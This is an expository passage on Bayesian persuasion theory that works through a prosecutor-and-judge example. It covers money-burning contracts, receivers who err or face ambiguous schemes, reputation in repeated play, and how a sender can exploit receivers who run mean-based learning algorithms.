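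With the penalty, convicting an innocent person costs the prosecutor more than it is worth to him, so he tells the truth. Without it, he calls everyone guilty. The judge therefore hears "guilty" for all the guilty defendants and 3/7 of the innocent ones, and she convicts whenever she hears it. The prosecutor wins 60 percent of cases and never burns any money. The lottery serves the same purpose as the clerk's coin in section 2, because the prosecutor doesn't choose which contract he draws.

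Geffner proves that in any game with finitely many states and actions, the best lottery over such burning contracts gives the sender exactly the persuasion value. If the sender can also pay the receiver, his best payoff equals that of a persuader who can commit to a scheme and reward the receiver for following his advice. The receiver must not see which contract is drawn. If the judge could see the draw, the prosecutor would win 30 percent of cases with the penalty and none without it, or 17 percent on average. He would do better to accept the penalty every time and win 30 percent.

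The judge must still know the odds of the lottery, and a court must be able to establish the truth after the verdict. The second assumption is hard to defend for a trial but more reasonable for a defective product. The prosecutor also needs the judge to listen to him, since there is another equilibrium in which she ignores whatever he says.

Paying the receiver removes that last risk. If payoffs are in money, the prosecutor can offer the judge 0.4 for every conviction and promise to burn a large sum after any acquittal, so that he never wants to see an acquittal. Convicting everyone then gives her 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, the same as acquitting everyone. Geffner's results imply that she convicts every defendant in every equilibrium, provided she breaks ties in his favor. The prosecutor gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, his full persuasion value, without giving her any information.

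## Worst-case theory: small errors about the scheme, and ambiguous schemes

Suppose the prosecutor is again committed to his scheme, but the judge is slightly wrong about it. She may have read the laboratory's error rate in a badly rounded report, or estimated it from a few old cases. The prosecutor knows how large her error can be but not its direction. Worst-case theory finds the highest payoff he can guarantee himself despite her error.

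### Breaking and repairing the textbook scheme

The best scheme from section 1 labels 3/7 of innocent defendants "guilty", or about 42.9 percent. A judge who thinks the rate is 43 percent has a posterior of 0.499 after "guilty", so she acquits everyone. The prosecutor loses all his convictions because of an error of a seventh of a percentage point. If she makes an equally small error in the other direction, she convicts as before. If she is equally likely to err either way, he wins 30 percent of cases on average, the same as if he told the truth.

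The repair is to mislabel fewer people. If the judge may overestimate the rate by up to e, the prosecutor lowers it to 3/7 − e. Her estimate is then at most 3/7, she convicts on "guilty", and his payoff is

0.3 + 0.7(3/7 − e) = 0.6 − 0.7e.

| Largest overestimate e | Share of the innocent labelled "guilty" | True posterior after "guilty" | Payoff, repaired scheme | Guaranteed payoff, textbook scheme |
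|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.429 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.419 | 0.506 | 0.593 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.379 | 0.531 | 0.565 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.329 | 0.566 | 0.530 | 0 |
| 3/7 | 0 | 1 | 0.300 | 0 |

The repaired scheme has an obedience margin, meaning that the true posterior lies strictly inside the region where the judge wants to convict. If she may also underestimate the share of guilty defendants who get the label, by up to d, the same calculation gives a conviction probability of 0.6 − 0.7e − 0.3d.

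As with the 0.501 scheme in section 1, this works only if her estimate falls when the real rate does.

### From wrong beliefs to nearly best decisions

*Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (Chen and Lin, 2023) and *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) extend this repair to almost any persuasion problem. They replace errors about the scheme with the more general idea of a δ-best response, a receiver strategy whose expected payoff is within δ of the best available.

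Errors in the posterior fit this definition. Suppose the receiver's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and her posterior is within ε of the true one in total variation distance, meaning that the two beliefs differ by at most ε on the probability of any event. She then misjudges each action's expected payoff by at most ε. She may overrate the action she picks by ε and underrate the best one by ε, so she loses at most 2ε. The judge can lose this much. If the true posterior is 0.52 and she believes it is just under 0.5, she acquits and is right 48 percent of the time instead of 52. To protect himself, the prosecutor has to aim for a posterior of 0.5 + ε. He then wins 0.3/(0.5 + ε) of his cases, or 0.577 when ε is 0.02.

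ε may come from estimating the scheme using too few cases, and δ may come from the regret of a receiver who is still learning. The definition also covers a receiver who understands the scheme but chooses erratically, as in the quantal response model, where people are more likely to choose better actions but don't always choose the best one.

### The perturbation proof

Chen and Lin have the sender recommend, with probability α, the receiver's best action in the actual state, and otherwise follow his original scheme. If the receiver was willing to follow the original recommendations, she now strictly prefers to, and the sender's payoff changes by at most α when his payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If a judge may be off by δ = 0.01 after each signal, α = 0.02 gives the prosecutor enough margin, and he still wins 59.4 percent of cases.

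Their theorem requires each state to have a single best action and each action to be the best one in some state. This excludes the lawmaker of section 2, who prefers the status quo only when she is unsure which reform is good. Lin and Chen need only that no action is weakly dominated, meaning that no other action, or random mix of others, does at least as well in every state. It follows that for each action there is some belief at which it beats every other action by at least a fixed amount, G. Their proof builds the safer scheme in four steps, shown here for the courtroom with δ = 0.01 and G = 1:

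1. Start from the best scheme, with posteriors of 0.5 and 0.
2. Move each posterior a fraction slightly above δ/G of the way toward a belief at which the intended action wins by G. For conviction, this is certainty of guilt, so 0.5 becomes 0.505. The posterior of 0 stays where it is.
3. The posteriors now average 0.303 instead of 0.3, which no scheme can produce. Add another signal on the other side of the prior to bring the average back. Here it reveals innocence and appears just under 1 percent of the time.
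4. The judge now prefers conviction after "guilty" by more than δ, and the prosecutor wins 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.594 of his cases.

Step 3 requires the prior to give every state a positive probability. If a state has zero probability, no scheme can make the receiver consider it possible, and if it is very rare, the correction can greatly reduce the sender's payoff.

The same construction in reverse limits how much the sender can gain from a careless receiver. For any scheme and any δ-best response that is good for the sender, we can perturb the scheme until that response is exactly best. His payoff is then at most U*. Since the perturbation changes his payoff only slightly, his original payoff was at most slightly above U*.

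Let p be the prior probability of the least likely state, and let the sender's payoffs lie between −B and B. For δ below Gp/2, Lin and Chen prove that:

- a sender facing a receiver who is within δ of the best action after every signal can guarantee at least U* − 2B(1 + 2/p)δ/G;
- a sender facing a receiver who may randomize, and is within δ only on average, can guarantee at least U* − 4B√((1 + 2/p)δ/G);
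- no sender gets more than U* + 2B(1 + 2/p)δ/G from either receiver.

These formulas are useful for showing how the loss shrinks with δ, but much less useful for estimating its size. With the prosecutor's payoffs recentered at −1/2 and 1/2, so that B = 1/2, the upper bounds on the loss at δ = 0.01 are 0.077 and 0.55. The true losses in the courtroom example are 0.006 and 0.145.

### Why random errors cost more

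A judge who must be nearly right after every signal has to convict once the prosecutor's margin is large enough, but one who must be nearly right only on average can concentrate all her permitted error in a few cases.

Suppose that after "guilty" the judge's chance of being right is higher by t if she convicts than if she acquits. Each acquittal then lowers her expected accuracy by t, so if she tolerates an overall loss of δ, she can acquit after "guilty" in up to a share δ/t of all cases. The prosecutor can reduce this share by raising t, but he must then label fewer people "guilty", which lowers the conviction rate by about 0.6t. His total loss is roughly 0.6t + δ/t, which is smallest at t = √(δ/0.6), where it is about 2√(0.6δ).

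Lin and Chen's exact result for a prior of μ₀ below 1/2 is that the prosecutor loses at least 2√(2μ₀δ) − δ. If μ₀ = 0.3 and the judge gives up one correct decision in a hundred (δ = 0.01), this is 0.145, or 14.5 convictions per hundred defendants. The prosecutor does best by aiming for a posterior of 0.574, which means labelling 52 defendants in a hundred "guilty". In the worst case the judge acquits about seven of them, leaving 45.5 convictions.

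| δ | Payoff if the judge is within δ after every signal | Payoff if she is within δ only on average | Payoff if her errors favor the prosecutor as much as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.001 | 0.599 | 0.552 | 0.601 |
| 0.01 | 0.594 | 0.455 | 0.610 |
| 0.1 | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.700 |

The last column rises only in proportion to δ. Each conviction the prosecutor gains beyond 60 in a hundred reduces the judge's correct decisions by one, taking her below the 70 she could get by acquitting everyone.

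The source of the judge's errors therefore matters more than the average loss they cause. A judge who overestimates the mislabelling rate by up to 0.05 loses at most 0.035 correct decisions per case. If the prosecutor knew only this bound on the judge's loss, he would have to allow for a loss of about 0.25 himself. Because he knows that the errors come from an estimate that is off by at most 0.05, he can limit his loss to 0.035.

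### Actions with no margin

When the receiver has a dominated action, even the smallest error can reduce the sender's payoff to zero. In Chen and Lin's example, two states are equally likely. The sender gets 1 if the receiver takes the first action in the first state, and the receiver gets 1 if she takes the second action in the second state. All other payoffs are 0.

These payoffs fit a hotel that lends umbrellas for free. A guest with an umbrella gains if it rains and loses nothing if it stays dry, but the hotel prefers that guests not take umbrellas on dry days. Suppose it rains half the time and the hotel posts a perfect forecast. A guest who sees "dry" is indifferent. If she leaves the umbrella, the hotel gets its highest possible payoff of 1/2, but she may just as well take it, and then the hotel gets 0. If she suspects that the forecast is wrong even once in a thousand days, she strictly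 prefers to take it.

The hotel cannot fix this problem, because the guest never strictly prefers to leave the umbrella behind, whatever she believes. The same problem arose with the judge in section 3 who convicted only when certain of guilt. If carrying an umbrella reduced the guest's payoff by 0.05, she would leave it behind whenever she thought the chance of rain was below 5 percent, and small doubts about the forecast would do no harm.

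### Ties and imperfect commitment

Even a receiver who makes no errors can lower the sender's payoff when she is indifferent. Section 1 gave the condition under which the sender gets U* without relying on her to break ties in his favor. In *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, Lipnowski and colleagues show that when this condition fails, the sender's equilibrium payoffs fill the whole interval from what he could secure if every tie went against him up to U*. For the prosecutor who regards the death penalty as worse than acquittal, any payoff from 0 to 0.6 is possible at a prior of 0.3.

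The interval shrinks to U* when extra information can replace a favorable tie-break, as the move from 0.5 to 0.501 did in section 1. In finite models this fails only by coincidence, when for some action and some set of states, the most the receiver could gain by choosing that action over her next best one is exactly zero. A small change in her payoffs would either make this maximum gain positive or make the action one she never chooses. Lipnowski and colleagues use a receiver with the hotel guest's payoffs to show that the condition can fail even when no two actions are identical.

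Lipnowski and colleagues also prove that a sender with transparent motives is safe from the small doubts about commitment in section 3 if and only if he gets U* without favorable tie-breaking. The prosecutor is safe. When the binding probability ρ is above 0.7, he can announce a mislabelling rate just below 3/7 − (1 − ρ)/ρ, and the judge will convict on "guilty" even if an unbound prosecutor would use that label for all the innocent and none of the guilty. This guarantees the prosecutor essentially 0.3 + 0.3ρ or more in every equilibrium, which is 0.585 at ρ = 0.95.

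In other worst-case models, the sender is unsure about the receiver. In *Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (Kosterina, 2022), the sender does not know the receiver's prior, and in *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2021), the sender does not know the receiver's payoffs. In both, the receiver still knows the scheme and updates on it correctly.

### A judge who knows only a set of schemes

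In section 2, a clerk tossed a coin to decide whether each case went to a strict laboratory, which never implicates the innocent, or a lax one, which implicates 6/7 of them. The judge knew the odds. Now suppose she has no idea what the odds are and is averse to ambiguity, meaning that she dislikes risks whose probabilities she doesn't know. In the simplest version of this aversion, she evaluates each choice by its worst case among the possibilities she considers.

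After a "guilty" result, her posterior could be anything from 1/3, if every case goes to the lax laboratory, to 1, if every case goes to the strict one. She convicts because a conviction is right with probability at least 1/3, while the probability that an acquittal is right could be 0.

But suppose she chooses a rule before seeing any result. If she convicts on "guilty", she might decide only 40 cases in 100 correctly, because the lax laboratory implicates 60 innocent people. If she always acquits, she decides 70 correctly whatever the odds, so she plans to acquit. The same cautious judge reaches opposite verdicts depending on when she chooses, and most of the debate about ambiguous persuasion is about whether to assume she chooses before or after seeing the result.

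Beauchêne, Li and Li (2019), who started this literature, let the receiver choose after she sees the signal. She updates separately on every scheme she thinks possible, then takes the action with the highest worst-case expected payoff across those schemes. Cheng (2020), in *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, illustrates how much the sender can gain from this. A politician wants a voter to choose the status quo over a new policy, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The new policy gives the voter a payoff of 2 if it is good and −1 if it is bad, while the status quo gives her 0. She chooses the status quo only if she thinks the new policy is bad with probability at least 2/3. With a known scheme, the politician can get the status quo at most three-quarters of the time.

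With an ambiguous scheme, the sender commits to reveal the truth in one of two messages but leaves open which message means "good". Either message might be proof that the policy is bad, so the voter plays safe whichever she sees, as he wants. He must leave the choice of code to a third party, or to a draw from an urn with an unknown mix of balls, because if he chose it himself, she could work out which code he would prefer.

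The prosecutor could do even more damage with a similar trick. Under one code, nine in ten guilty defendants get the label "red" and everyone else gets "blue", and under the other code the colors are swapped. Whichever color the judge sees, the probability of guilt is either 1 or 0.04, depending on the code. In the worst case, she has no chance of being right if she acquits and a 4 percent chance if she convicts. If she can't hedge by tossing a coin, she convicts every defendant, and the prosecutor's payoff is 1 instead of 0.6.

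### Cheng's objection

Cheng points out that this receiver acts against her own earlier preferences, which economists call dynamic inconsistency. Before she sees a message, the voter knows that always choosing the new policy would give her an average payoff of 0.5 under either code, and that always choosing the status quo would give her 0. In the courtroom, a judge who always acquits is right in 70 cases out of 100 under both color codes, while the judge above is right in 30.

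Cheng then assumes that the receiver makes the best plan in advance and follows it. If both sides judge ambiguous schemes by the worst case, ambiguity can't give the sender more than U*. The proof uses the minimax theorem, which gives conditions under which the order of maximizing and minimizing doesn't matter. The theorem implies that the receiver's cautious plan is also a best response to one particular scheme in the set, so the sender could have committed to that scheme alone and got the same behavior. Because the sender values an ambiguous scheme by its worst case, it can't be worth more to him than that single scheme, and no single scheme is worth more than U*.

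Some receivers have no chance to plan. A voter who comes across a leaflet may not think about its author's methods until she has read it, so the model of Beauchêne, Li and Li may describe her better. A judge who hears cases every week can choose a rule in advance. In an experiment by Shishkin and Ortoleva that Cheng cites, which used the politician's coded messages, most subjects behaved as if they had followed a plan.

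### What ambiguity can still add

Cheng's result requires the sender to be as cautious as the receiver. A less cautious sender can sometimes gain. Cheng shows that he gains at every level of caution below hers if and only if some other scheme would raise his payoff without lowering hers, assuming she kept responding as she does to the scheme that is best for him when she knows which scheme he uses. The politician has no such scheme.

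Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication*, allow both sides to be cautious to varying degrees and still assume that the receiver follows her plan. They prove that ambiguity never helps the sender if the receiver has only two actions. For the receiver to gain from a more informative scheme without responding to it optimally, she would have to use part of its information. With two actions she can't, because any response that isn't optimal either ignores the information or does the opposite of what it suggests. The prosecutor therefore cannot get more than 0.6 by being vague with a judge who plans ahead.

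With three actions, both sides can gain. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a regulator tests banks that are equally likely to be weak or sound, and an investor then chooses between two productive investments and a speculative bet. The payoffs, with the regulator's first, are:

| | Cautious investment | Bold investment | Speculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks are weak | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −4, 2 |
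| Banks are sound | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | −4, −4 |

When the investor knows the scheme, the regulator does best by recommending the bold investment in three-quarters of the cases where the banks are sound and the cautious one otherwise. After a cautious recommendation, the investor believes the banks are sound with probability 0.2, which is just enough to stop her from speculating. The regulator and the investor each get 1.25 on average.

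This scheme is equivalent to using a fully revealing test with probability 3/4 and a test that always recommends caution with probability 1/4. If the investor follows the recommendations, the revealing test gives each side a payoff of 1.5 and the other test gives each side 0.5. The regulator would like to use the revealing test more often, but an investor who knew the probabilities would then take "cautious" as a strong sign of weak banks and speculate.

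When the choice of test is ambiguous, an investor who is averse to ambiguity behaves as if the worse test were more likely than it is. If she gives it double weight, the regulator can use the revealing test with probability 6/7, because she acts as if that probability were 3/4 and still follows the recommendations. Each side's average payoff rises to 1.36. This depends on both sides agreeing that the revealing test is better. If the investor thought it was worse, her caution would make her more likely to speculate.

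The gain requires the regulator to set the odds precisely while both sides still treat them as ambiguous. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this tension and suggest that a regulator could meet both conditions by giving the testing body more or less discretion.

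## Repeated play: reputation and receivers that learn

A common defense of the standard model is that the receiver can learn the scheme without being told it. A judge who hears the same prosecutor's cases for years, and later finds out who was guilty, could work out how often the prosecutor's "guilty" signal is wrong. The prosecutor would then have to care what his signals mean, and he might reach the 0.6 conviction probability even if no one publishes the scheme.

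The prosecutor does better with judges who learn mechanically than with judges who think about his motives. He gets 0.3 if each judge studies the full record and reasons about his incentives, and about 0.6 if the judge repeats whatever has worked best so far. Some other senders can get more than U* from a receiver who learns this way.

### Judges who read the whole record

*Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) studies a patient sender who meets a new receiver in every period. Each period has its own state, which the sender sees before sending any message he likes. The receiver can see every past message and state, but not the probabilities with which the sender chose the messages. She cares only about her own decision.

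In the courtroom example, each judge hears one case and has the file on all the earlier ones. Judges can punish a false accusation by ignoring the prosecutor's labels for a while. To use the 3/7 scheme, the prosecutor must tell the truth about four in seven innocent defendants, although calling them "guilty" would win him convictions. He is willing to lie about some innocent defendants and not others only if each false accusation loses him exactly one later conviction.

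That happens if judges ignore him for an average of 3⅓ cases after each false accusation. In 100 cases where judges listen, he wins 60 convictions and makes 30 false accusations, so judges ignore him in another 100 cases. He therefore wins 60 of 200 cases, or 0.3 per case, which makes 3⅓ cases worth one conviction, as required.

He could earn the same 0.3 by always telling the truth. The threat that judges will ignore him is then enough to keep him honest, and they never have to carry it out. The judges much prefer this, since they decide all cases correctly instead of 70 in 100.

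Best and Quigley show that the most a patient sender can average is the highest value, over all schemes, of

Σ μ₀(ω) × (the lowest payoff among the signals he uses in state ω).

Whenever he uses two signals in the same state, the punishment for the better one has to wipe out its advantage. The formula gives these payoffs for senders from earlier sections:

| Sender | One case, unseen scheme | Many cases, full and accurate record | Known scheme (U*) |
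|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Think tank advising a lawmaker | 1 | 1.5 | 1.625 |
| Prosecutor whose judge convicts only when certain | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A patient sender reaches U* if and only if the record is accurate and his best scheme uses one fixed signal per state. Kamenica and Lin's theorem from section 2 implies that, with finitely many states and actions, a sender whose best scheme has this form generically doesn't need commitment. So a full record takes a sender all the way to U* mainly in special cases, such as the judge who convicts only when certain, or when the receiver chooses from a continuous range of actions.

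Errors in the record lower the prosecutor's payoff further. Suppose the record shows the truth about each defendant only 90 percent of the time. Judges will then sometimes punish an honest prosecutor because a guilty defendant he accused appears innocent in the record. His payoff falls to 0.3 × (1 − 0.1/0.9), or about 0.267. Longer records don't help, because each judge must still believe that the prosecutor has a reason to be honest in her own case.

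Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, derive the same limit of 0.3 for a prosecutor with an accurate record. They also show that he would get the full 0.6 if judges could see the probabilities he used in past cases as well as the results. He would always use 3/7, because judges would ignore him forever if he departed from it. When judges see only the results, they can't tell whether a particular false accusation was one of the permitted ones.

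### Better records

Best and Quigley propose a device to fix this, which they call a "coin and cup". In the courtroom it could work like this:

1. Before each case, the prosecutor draws one of seven numbered balls in front of the judge. He looks at the number but doesn't show it to her.
2. He learns whether the defendant is guilty. He labels all the guilty "guilty", and labels an innocent defendant "guilty" only if the number is 1, 2 or 3.
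3. After the verdict, the judge looks at the ball and adds its number to the record.

When the judge decides, the label "guilty" still leads to a posterior of 0.5. But later judges can check every label against the rule, so the prosecutor never breaks it and gets 0.6 without being punished. A defendant's birthday would work as well as a ball if the judge learned it only after the verdict. If the record is wrong 10 percent of the time, the device still gives the prosecutor 0.58, because judges punish him by mistake only when the ball shows 4 to 7.

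Best and Quigley's other device, a "review aggregator", handles errors even better. A court office gives the prosecutor a good or bad rating. A good rating lasts for a long, fixed number of cases, after which the office counts the false accusations in its records. If the count is below a set limit, he keeps the good rating for another round. Otherwise he gets a bad rating for a fixed period, during which judges ignore him. Judges see only the current rating and don't know when the next count is due.

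Near the end of a round, a prosecutor with some of his allowance left will label everyone "guilty". The judge would acquit if she knew her case came at this point, but she doesn't know where in the round it falls. She can respond only to his average behavior, as with the clerk's coin in section 2, so she convicts. Over a long round the errors in the record also average out, so an obedient prosecutor almost never fails the count. If he is patient enough, he can get a payoff arbitrarily close to 0.6.

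In the published version, *Persuasion for the long run* (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2024), Best and Quigley also show that when receivers see only coarse summary statistics of the sender's past, he can get the full payoff of any communication equilibrium he prefers to one-shot cheap talk, including Bayesian persuasion. Publishing less about his past can therefore make him more persuasive.

The judges still need to know how the office sets its limit, because a good rating from an office that tolerates 60 false accusations in 100 cases should not convince anyone. With the aggregator, they need to know the office's rule instead of the prosecutor's scheme. The rule is easier to publish because it doesn't change from case to case.

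Best and Quigley compare their theory with a 2002 rule of the National Association of Securities Dealers, which required American brokerages to publish the overall distribution of their recommendations. "Buy" recommendations fell from 60 to 42 percent of the total, and prices reacted more strongly to them, as one would expect if the published distribution made the advice more credible. But regulators changed several other rules for analysts at about the same time, so the disclosure may not explain all of the change.

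### A reputation for lying at a fixed rate

Mathevet and colleagues keep the full record but change what judges believe about the prosecutor. With some probability β, which may be tiny, he is a rule-follower who labels all guilty defendants correctly and always mislabels the same share πB of the innocent. Otherwise he is the usual prosecutor who wants convictions. Judges don't know which type he is, but they update β, his reputation, as the record grows. They know πB, which must be below 3/7 for a known rule-follower to win convictions.

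As the prosecutor becomes more patient, his payoff in every equilibrium is at least about 0.3 + 0.7πB, the payoff of a known rule-follower. This follows from a general theorem by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine. The prosecutor can always copy the rule-follower. If judges expect something else, the results will surprise them, and each surprise makes them more confident that he is the rule-follower. They can be badly surprised only a limited number of times, and the convictions he loses in the meantime matter little to a very patient prosecutor.

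Reputation lets judges respond to a false accusation without ignoring the prosecutor afterward, a punishment that benefited no one. A false accusation lowers his reputation β, and an honest "innocent" raises it. He gives up some reputation to win a case now and rebuilds it to win cases later, so he keeps most of the value.

Mathevet and colleagues also describe how he behaves in his best equilibrium:

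- When his reputation is very high, he labels everyone "guilty" and judges still convict.
- At middling levels, he mislabels innocent people at random, somewhat more often than the rule-follower, and judges convict on every "guilty".
- At low levels, judges are indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and he loses some value to punishment, as he would without a reputation.

As he becomes more patient, the middle range expands to cover almost every reputation, and his mislabelling rate in it approaches 3/7, even if the rule-follower mislabels much less often. In that case, though, the patient sender's payoff doesn't approach 0.6, because his behavior reveals that he isn't the rule-follower and he loses his reputation too quickly.

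His payoff in the limit depends on how often he can lie without damaging his reputation. If πB is 2/7, each false accusation is 1.5 times as likely to come from the ordinary prosecutor as from the rule-follower, and each honest "innocent" is 1.25 times as likely to come from the rule-follower. The two effects balance if he mislabels a share x of the innocent such that

x log 1.5 = (1 − x) log 1.25,

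which gives x = 0.355 and a payoff of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.355 = 0.55. The same calculation for other values of πB gives:

| Share πB of the innocent that the rule-follower mislabels | Payoff in any equilibrium is at least | Payoff in the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1/7 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 2/7 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| just below 3/7 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A reputation for complete honesty is therefore useless to a very patient prosecutor, because a single false accusation destroys it. To get 0.6, he needs judges to think he might be someone who lies at almost exactly the rate they can tolerate. The last column assumes that his best payoff rises with his reputation and that a patient prosecutor lies more often when his reputation is higher. Mathevet and colleagues found both patterns in their computations and then assumed them.

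A prosecutor with limited patience can do worse when πB is very close to 3/7. The rule-follower and the ordinary prosecutor then behave almost identically, so an honest report barely improves his reputation. Mathevet and colleagues prove that, for any fixed degree of patience, a πB close enough to 3/7 leaves him with a payoff of little more than 0.3 at all but the highest reputations. In their computations with a prior of 0.25, where judges tolerate a mislabelling rate of up to 1/3, a prosecutor who discounts each period by 5 or 10 percent does better with a πB of 0.2 than 0.3 at all reputations up to 0.85.

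In this model the judges no longer need to know the scheme, but their prior must give some weight to roughly the right one. Lin and Liu cite related work by Harry Pei, in which the sender's private information about how much he dislikes lying plays a similar role.

### A judge who rations her verdicts

All these judges hear a single case. A judge who stays for many cases can use quotas, which don't require her to learn the truth about any defendant. With quotas, a patient sender with transparent motives can get the full persuasion value, which is the result from Jain mentioned in Section 3.

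The judge divides her career into long blocks of, say, 1,000 cases and plans to convict 600 defendants in each. She follows the prosecutor's labels until he has said "guilty" 600 times, after which she acquits everyone else in the block, or "innocent" 400 times, after which she convicts everyone else. He wins 600 cases whatever he does, so he is willing to use the 3/7 scheme, and she is willing to believe him.

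Toward the end of a block, the judge may have to ignore her beliefs about a defendant to meet her quota. These cases are a tiny share of a long block, and Jain's notion of equilibrium allows for such small mistakes, while the stricter one mentioned in section 3 does not. Jain also shows that when the states are independent, quotas and any other statistical test of this kind can achieve only the payoffs of Lin and Liu's credible schemes, or averages of them. A car dealer who prefers to sell her bad cars is therefore no better off with a buyer who keeps count for years.

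### Receivers who only look at results

Lin and Chen replace the reasoning receiver with one who follows a learning algorithm. In each of T rounds:

1. The receiver uses past results to choose a rule that says how she will respond to each signal, possibly at random.
2. The sender chooses a scheme for this round. He may know the receiver's rule, and nothing binds him to the scheme he used before.
3. He learns the state and sends a signal, and she acts according to her rule.
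4. Both get their payoffs, and she learns enough about hers to update. The payoff of the action she took is sufficient.

She never sees a scheme, and she doesn't even need to know the prior.

Persuasion and cheap talk are equivalent in this game. The receiver has already fixed her responses when the sender chooses his scheme, so committing to it in advance gains him nothing, as with the hidden rulebook in section 2. But her rule for the next round depends on what his signals have meant so far. If he labels everyone "guilty" today, he may win today, but he also teaches her to acquit in later rounds. A receiver who learns from the past reacts to changes in the scheme after a delay. For a sender who cares about his average payoff, that is nearly as good as a receiver who sees the scheme.

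Lin and Chen measure the quality of her learning by her regret, which compares her results with what she could have earned by a simpler rule. Let d be any rule that assigns one action to each signal. Her contextual regret is the largest value, over all such rules, of

E[ Σ v(ωₜ, d(sₜ)) − v(ωₜ, aₜ) ],

where v is her payoff and the sum runs over all rounds. If the label "guilty" was right 60 times out of 100, and she decided 55 of those cases correctly, then she has a regret of 5 for that label.

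Swap regret uses a stricter comparison, in which d may also depend on the action she took, so it becomes d(sₜ, aₜ). She has swap regret if she could have done better by replacing one of her actions with another wherever she took it. For example, she may have no regret about "guilty" overall, but would have done better to convict every time she postponed the case after hearing "guilty". A learner has no regret, or no swap regret, if the corresponding total grows more slowly than T, so that the average per round goes to zero.

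### What the sender can and cannot get

If the sender uses the same scheme in every round, the receiver's average behavior over the T rounds is a response to that scheme, and her regret per round is the payoff this response loses compared with the best one. So if her regret per round is δ, her average behavior is a δ-best response in the sense of section 5. The sender can therefore earn at least U* minus a term of order √(regret/T) by using a scheme with an obedience margin. He needs only an upper bound on her regret and doesn't need to know her algorithm.

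So a prosecutor facing a judge who can't see his scheme gets 0 in a single case, but nearly 0.6 per case if the judge learns over many cases. Lin and Chen show that the square root is unavoidable. Whatever the prosecutor does, even if he adapts to the judge's behavior, some low-regret learning algorithm limits him to U* minus a term of that order, for the reason given in section 5. Standard algorithms have regret of order √T, so the shortfall shrinks like T to the power −1/4, and halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds.

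The next result limits how much the sender can gain by changing his scheme during play. To prove this for the courtroom example, suppose the judge convicts a share c of all defendants, and a share g of all defendants are both guilty and convicted. If she had acquitted everyone instead, she would have gained c − g correct decisions and lost g. Her regret per round, δ, is therefore at least c − 2g. Since g can't exceed 0.3, c is at most 0.6 + δ.

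For example, the prosecutor could tell the truth in the first 400 cases and label everyone "guilty" after that. In those 400 cases, the judge convicts only the 120 guilty defendants. She goes on trusting "guilty" until it has been wrong as often as right, which takes about 300 more cases, with 90 guilty and 210 innocent defendants. By then he has 420 convictions in 700 cases, a rate of 0.6. His early honesty lets him lie more later, but he would have got the same overall rate from the 3/7 scheme.

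In general, a receiver with more than two actions needs low swap regret for the limit to hold. Lin and Chen's proof treats each pair of a signal and the action she took after it as a single signal from an imaginary scheme. The posteriors after these pairs average to the prior, as they must for any scheme. Since her swap regret is low, the action in each pair is nearly a best response. The upper bound from section 5 then limits the sender to at most U* plus a term of order (swap regret)/T, even if he knows her algorithm and sees her rule before choosing each scheme.

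The possible shortfall is therefore much larger than the possible excess, but both shrink to zero as T grows. Over a long enough period, a receiver without swap regret gives the sender about what he would get if she could see his scheme. This result is the strongest support for the claim that repetition can substitute for knowing the scheme.

### Swapping the signals halfway

Many popular learning algorithms have low regret but not low swap regret. Lin and Chen focus on mean-based algorithms, such as multiplicative weights, follow-the-perturbed-leader and EXP3. These nearly always choose the action that would have earned the most in total over past rounds with the same signal. A sender can exploit a receiver that uses one of these algorithms, as the following game shows.

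The states A and B are equally likely, and the receiver has three actions. R is safe and always pays her nothing. M is a bet on B. L is a bet on A with a tiny prize, ε. The payoffs, with the sender's first, are:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0, ε | 0, −1 | −2, 0 |
| State B | 0, −1 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |

The sender wants the receiver to play it safe when the state is B. If she knows the scheme, he can't gain from this, because she prefers M to R whenever B is more likely than A. When she chooses R, A is at least as likely as B, so R gives him nothing on average. U* is therefore 0, and a single round of cheap talk also gives him 0.

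Against a mean-based receiver, the sender sends signal 1 in state A and signal 2 in state B for the first half of the game, then swaps the two signals for the second half.

| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 is sent in state | A | B |
| Her record for signal 1 | always A | share of B rises from 0 to 1/2 |
| Her response to signal 1 | L | R, after a short delay |
| His payoff each time | 0 | 2 |
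| Signal 2 is sent in state | B | A |
| Her record for signal 2 | always B | share of B falls from 1 to 1/2 |
| Her response to signal 2 | M | M |
| His payoff each time | 0 | 0 |

Suppose there are 4,000 rounds, so that each signal appears about 1,000 times in each half. By the end of the first half, playing M after signal 1 would have lost her 1,000 in total, R would have earned 0, and L would have earned slightly more. In the second half, signal 1 always means B, so L loses 1 each time and soon falls behind R. M gains 1 each time, but it needs all 1,000 remaining uses to make up for its earlier losses. So she plays R after signal 1 for almost all of the second half. The sender earns 2 about 1,000 times, or 1/2 per round. Lin and Chen's exact result is 1/2 minus a term that goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

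After signal 2, M has a lead of 1,000 halfway through the game, and the receiver keeps choosing it while the lead shrinks to zero. She gains 1,000 in the first half and loses it in the second, so her total payoff is about 0. It would have been 2,000 if the sender had never swapped the signals.

She has almost no regret, because over the whole game each signal meant A and B equally often, and no fixed response to either would have earned her more than 0. But she would have earned 1,000 more by playing M every time she played R after signal 1 in the second half, so her swap regret is about a quarter per round. An algorithm with low swap regret would switch to M, and the sender's profit would disappear.

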